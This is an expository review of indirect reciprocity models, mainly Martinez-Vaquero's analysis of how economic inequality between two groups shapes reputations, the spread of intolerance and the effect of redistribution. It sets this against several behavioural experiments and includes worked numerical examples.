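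Experiments give these norms only partial support. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in 16 scenarios. Participants rated donors who refused to help a good recipient lower than those who refused to help a bad one, as the leading eight require. But *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* reports earlier rating experiments in which people judged refusing to help a bad person as neutral, whereas the leading eight treat it as good. Tateishi and Imada did not vary the donor's earlier reputation, so we cannot tell from their results which of the three families people follow.

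### From a Gini coefficient to economic stress

Martinez-Vaquero assumes that a group's income is proportional to how often its members can afford to help. If group A makes up a share y of the population, and the two groups have stresses e_A and e_B, average stress is e = y × e_A + (1 − y) × e_B. The Gini coefficient is then

G = y × (1 − y) × (e_B − e_A) / (1 − e)

A positive G means that group A is better off. Rearranging the formula gives each group's stress for a chosen Gini and a fixed average:

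e_A = e − (1 − e) × G / y

e_B = e + (1 − e) × G / (1 − y)

Suppose the favoured group is 70 per cent of the population and average stress is 0.3. With a Gini of 0.1, the rich group's stress is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.2, and the poor group's is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.53. With a Gini of 0.3, the highest possible in this example, the stresses are 0 and 1, so the rich can always help and the poor never can. In the Cologne trust game, a Gini of 0.3 meant only that rich players started with four times as much as poor ones.

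### A reputation update by hand

In the example with a Gini of 0.1, suppose everyone is tolerant, follows a family II norm and starts with a good reputation. When each person first acts as a donor, every recipient is good, so every donor tries to help. Eighty per cent of the rich and 47 per cent of the poor succeed and stay good, which leaves 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 47 = 70 per cent of the population with a good reputation.

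In the next round, a rich donor meets a good recipient 70 per cent of the time and manages to help in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of all encounters. In the other 30 per cent, her recipient is bad, so she refuses to help and is good afterwards. So 86 per cent of the rich are good after this round. The same calculation for the poor gives 0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3, or 63 per cent.

The share of people with good reputations eventually settles at 85 per cent among the rich and 59 per cent among the poor, although both groups follow the same norm. The gap arises only because observers mistake inability for refusal. Across the whole population, the share settles at 1/(1 + e), or 77 per cent, whatever the Gini coefficient. More inequality doesn't change this overall share, but it shifts good reputations from the poor to the rich. With a Gini coefficient of 0.3, all of the rich have good reputations, but only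 23 per cent of the poor do.

Reputation also affects payoffs. If c is 1 and b is 2, and each person acts once as donor and once as recipient, people earn an average of 0.54 when the groups are equal. With a Gini of 0.1, the rich earn 0.57 and the poor 0.47. With a Gini of 0.3, the rich earn 0.63 and the poor 0.32. The poor save money by helping less often, but they lose more because others refuse to help them.

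### Poor people who favour the intolerant rich

Martinez-Vaquero's most surprising result comes from a population with a tolerant poor minority and an intolerant rich majority. Under a family II norm, with a Gini of 0.3, the poor intend to help the rich about three times as often as they intend to help one another, even though the rich never help them. The next table gives the solutions to the model's equations for this example at four levels of inequality.

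| Gini | Stress of the rich and the poor | Poor donors who intend to help a rich recipient | Poor donors who intend to help a poor recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 51% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 and 0.53 | 63% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.77 | 77% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 91% | 28% |

The poor favour the rich because they follow a norm of helping people with good reputations, not because they admire the rich or hope for something in return. The rich help one another reliably, which looks good to tolerant observers. They also refuse to help any poor person, but this harms their reputation only when the poor person has a good one, and fewer poor people do as inequality grows. The poor lose their good reputations because they can't afford to help.

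The intolerance of the rich does not cause this preference. If the rich were tolerant, the poor would intend to help them 100 per cent of the time and one another 23 per cent of the time, an even larger difference. At a Gini of 0.1, the poor slightly favour their own group. At 0.3, where the ratio is about three to one, the poor intend to favour the rich but never help anyone, because they have no means.

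The result also depends on the norm. With a Gini of 0.3 under family I, all of the poor end up with bad reputations because they can never afford to give the help that would restore them. Under this family, a donor with a bad reputation tries to help everyone, so the poor always intend to help both groups.

### When intolerance spreads

To find out whether intolerance can spread, Martinez-Vaquero adds a tiny number of intolerant people to one group and compares their average payoff with that of the group's other members. For any person, this payoff is

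b × [y × P(A helps her) + (1 − y) × P(B helps her)] − c × [y × P(she helps A) + (1 − y) × P(she helps B)]

Each P is the probability that the donor intends to help multiplied by the probability that she has the means. An intolerant member of group A never helps members of group B, so she saves the cost of helping them. But tolerant people in both groups judge her bad when she refuses a good member of B, so she receives less help. Intolerance begins to spread if she saves more than she loses.

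Martinez-Vaquero reports that minorities under high stress are especially vulnerable. A tolerant population that resists intolerance when its groups are equal can become vulnerable to it as inequality rises, even if average stress stays the same. The paper concludes that inequality can encourage intolerance more than the average level of stress does.

The payoff formula qualifies this conclusion. Under family II, a donor who has the means pays c to help a good recipient and keeps her own good reputation. The next donor she meets will want to help her, but will have the means only with probability 1 − e. Helping is therefore worthwhile if b × (1 − e) exceeds c. The donor's own stress does not affect this condition, because when she lacks the means she pays nothing and loses her reputation whatever she intended.

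When b is twice c, tolerance is therefore more profitable for both groups if average stress is below one half. A similar calculation for family I gives a condition that is no harder to meet. In the example, where average stress is 0.3, a few intolerant people could not spread through a fully tolerant population at any level of inequality. The intolerant majority in the table must have become intolerant in some other way, perhaps during an earlier period of greater hardship. Inequality can help intolerance start only where at least half of attempts to help fail, or where help is worth less than twice its cost.

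Once one group is intolerant, the other almost always becomes intolerant too, especially if the first group is the majority. Tolerant members of the second group give up some of their payoff to help people who never help them, so members who stop helping those people do better. The tolerant poor minority in the table would therefore probably not stay tolerant for long.

Under families I and II, a population in which both groups are intolerant stays intolerant, no matter how much the economy improves. Someone who begins to help the other group loses c and receives nothing from its members, who never help outsiders. Her own group also judges her bad and stops helping her. In the 2014 model, subsidies could restore tolerance in some conditions if they made it free for both groups to help each other. But intolerance could return when the subsidies stopped, unless the economy had improved by then.

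Family III is much more resistant to intolerance. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that a few intolerant people can never spread through a fully tolerant population that follows one of these norms, and that tolerance can sometimes return even after both groups have become intolerant. Under these stricter norms, a person who refuses to help a good recipient stays bad until she succeeds in helping another good one, so she loses more future help by refusing. However, people who lack the means to help also find it harder to recover their good reputation. If both groups have a stress of 0.3, 70 per cent of people are good under family III, compared with 77 per cent under family II, and cooperation is correspondingly lower.

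These results concern only how a rare behaviour starts to spread. Martinez-Vaquero did not work out whether it would eventually take over a whole group or settle at a lower level.

### When redistribution works

Martinez-Vaquero models redistribution as changing the two groups' stress levels without changing the average. If both groups are still tolerant, redistribution can prevent intolerance by dividing stress so that neither group is vulnerable. At some levels of average stress, no such division exists, so redistribution cannot help.

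Redistribution can sometimes also reverse intolerance that has taken over only the smaller group. The first step is to shift wealth towards the intolerant minority until tolerance becomes more profitable for its members. Once they are tolerant, a second redistribution may be necessary to make the population safe. In other cases this is impossible, and redistribution works only before intolerance appears. It does not work once both groups are intolerant.

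When b is twice c, a fully tolerant population can keep intolerance out without redistribution as long as average stress is below one half. Redistribution therefore matters most at intermediate stress, high enough for inequality to make tolerance fragile but low enough for a safe distribution to exist. Martinez-Vaquero assumes that redistribution costs nothing and describes the results as a best case.

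### Inability and refusal

The model assumes that observers treat a person who cannot help the same as one who chooses not to. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) tested a similar question with 90 pairs of people in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*. In one condition, the first player chose one of three dice to divide $10 between the two players. One die usually gave her all the money, another usually split it equally, and the third usually gave it all to her partner, but each die could produce any of the three results. The partner could then raise or lower her payoff by up to $9, at no cost to himself.

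Partners responded to both the result and the intention, but mostly to the result. On average, they gave $4.29 less after a selfish division than after an equal one, and $1.47 less if the first player had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. In another condition, the first player had to roll a die that made all three results equally likely. Partners still gave $2.17 less after a selfish division, about half the effect in the first condition.

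People thus hold others partly responsible for unintended results, but less so when those others had no control. Even the remaining $2.17 may not reflect blame, since the partner could have been trying to make the payoffs more equal. The partner was also the person who had lost out, whereas in the model all observers judge a failure to help.

Inability may matter less still when people choose whom to deal with in future. *To Punish or to Leave* predicted that people would choose partners by their intentions alone, because intentions are a better guide to future behaviour than accidents are. Reputation in the model is more like partner choice than punishment, since it mainly serves to decide who deserves help next.

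The assumption is more realistic when observers do not know how much others have. In Hauser and colleagues' public goods games, for example, players punished the poor more than the rich when incomes were hidden. But people in the model can see which group each donor belongs to, and one group fails to help much more often. They could infer that its members often lack the means, yet they never allow for this. With a Gini of 0.3, no poor person can help, and tolerant observers still condemn every poor donor who fails to help a good recipient.

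### Gifts, strategies and payoffs

Every gift in the model is worth b, so the rich can give more often than the poor but cannot give larger gifts. In Hackel and Zaki's experiment, people rated wealthier givers better than equally generous poorer ones because the wealthier givers' gifts were larger. Martinez-Vaquero cites that experiment as evidence that people favour the wealthy in the way the model predicts. But in the model, the rich have an advantage because the poor lose reputation when they fail to help, not because the rich give larger gifts. If larger gifts also earned better reputations in the model, the rich would probably gain an even greater advantage.

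Wealth has no direct effect on strategy either. Rich and poor people who follow the same norm make the same choices when they have the same reputation and the means to help. But in Nishi and colleagues' networks, richer players in highly unequal groups were less likely to cooperate than poorer ones when wealth was visible. If the rich in the model behaved this way, they would lose some of the good reputations they owe to their greater means.

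Payoffs determine which behaviour spreads, but they do not change anyone's stress. A poor person who receives help is no more able to help others afterwards, whereas players in the Cologne trust game could use their earnings in later rounds. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes this limitation as common, since most reputation models assume a fixed environment. In the tolerant example with a Gini of 0.1, the rich earn 0.57 and the poor 0.47, so the gap in resources would probably widen if people could use their payoffs to help others.

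### Inequality and group identity in a fishing game

The model suggests that economic inequality is more dangerous when it coincides with a division between social groups. *Playing nice in the sandbox* (van Klingeren, 2020) tested this idea with 344 people in Oxford and Utrecht. Groups of four shared a simulated fishing ground for 40 periods. In each period, players chose how much of their endowment to invest in fishing and kept the rest.

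At the start, each unit invested returned four, but the return fell as the stock of fish shrank. The stock could grow by a quarter each period, up to a maximum of 600 fish. Cooperating therefore meant limiting investment, and the players could keep the stock at its maximum by investing no more than 120 units in total, or 30 each.

In some groups everyone had 50 units per period, while in others two members had 60 and two had 40, giving a Gini coefficient of 0.1. To create group identities, van Klingeren divided participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then strengthened these identities with a team quiz. In some groups members differed only in endowment, in some only in identity, in some in both and in some in neither. When members differed in both, the two richer members always shared one identity and the two poorer members shared the other.

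Groups with only economic differences kept the most fish. Groups with both economic and identity differences did worse than the control groups later in the game, and identity differences alone had little effect. Van Klingeren concludes that economic inequality can promote cooperation unless it coincides with social differences.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the pattern suggests. In the regressions, both kinds of economically unequal group developed differently from the control groups over time, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.21). This last comparison matters most because it tests whether adding group identity changes the effect of inequality.

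Richer players invested slightly less when the groups differed only in endowments than when they also differed in identity (34.8 units compared with 36.4). Van Klingeren suggests that the rich were more willing to hold back for poorer people who shared their identity. The test overstates the certainty of this difference because it treats about 3,500 decisions from fewer than 100 people as independent.

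The artificial identities affected trust. In separate trust games, participants sent 57 per cent of their points to someone with the same identity and 46 per cent to someone with the other identity. Before they knew about the identities, they had sent 56 per cent to a stranger, so they seem to have trusted outsiders less rather than insiders more. However, van Klingeren found no evidence that lower trust explained the differences between groups in the fishing game.

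The experiment supports the model's general idea, but not its mechanism. Every player could afford the cooperative choice, and everyone could see the others' endowments and past investments, so no one could confuse being too poor to cooperate with refusing to. The experiment also had no groups in which the economic and identity differences cut across each other, so it cannot show whether the two differences must coincide to do harm or whether both need only be present.

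Being in the minority may also put people at a disadvantage, even when everyone has the same wealth. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) also models two groups, and lets people apply different norms to insiders and outsiders. Raising the majority's share of the population from 52 to 90 per cent greatly changed how fair some norms were to the two groups, although the norms remained stable.

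### Equal ability to help in current theory

Recent work on errors in reputation models still mostly assumes that everyone is equally able to help. Glynatsi and colleagues allow for donors who intend to help but fail, for instance because they lack resources, but they give everyone the same probability of failing. For two of the leading eight, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, they prove that cooperation is stable if

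b/c > 1 / [(1 − e) × (1 − u) × (1 − 2v)]

Here e is the probability that an intended act of help fails, u is the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help, and v is the probability that they assign the wrong reputation. If e is 0.3 and there are no other errors, help must be worth at least 1.43 times its cost. With e unchanged, the minimum rises to 1.76 times if u is 0.1 and v is 0.05. Among the leading eight norms, Staying (family III) remained stable under the widest range of errors.

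Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, studied missing information instead of errors, again with equally able players. They found that cooperation is no harder to sustain when observers miss some of a donor's actions and, when they do, leave her reputation unchanged. If observers see only half of her actions, each refusal is half as likely to harm her reputation, but the harm lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel out.

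Cooperation is harder to sustain when donors sometimes don't know a recipient's reputation. To keep cooperation complete, donors must help recipients whose reputations they don't know, including some who have refused to help others. In the most favourable case, b × q must be greater than c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. If b is twice c, donors must know it more than half of the time.

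Kim and Murase's result about missed actions also suggests a way to protect the poor. Suppose observers could recognise when a donor lacked the means to help, and then left her reputation unchanged. If everyone had the same stress, someone who chose to refuse would keep a bad reputation until she next had the means to help. Higher stress would make this wait longer but also reduce the help she missed in each encounter. These effects cancel, so cooperation would be stable whenever b is greater than c, however high the stress.

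With unequal groups, the effects do not cancel out exactly. A rich person who refuses can restore her reputation sooner than a poor person can, so she has less to lose. The condition becomes b × (1 − e) > c × (1 − the person's own stress), which is hardest for the rich to meet. In the example with a Gini of 0.1, the rich would keep cooperating only if help were worth at least 1.14 times its cost, compared with 1.43 times if observers made no allowance for inability. If they did make allowance, no one would lose a good reputation through poverty alone, but people would have a reason to pretend they could not afford to help.
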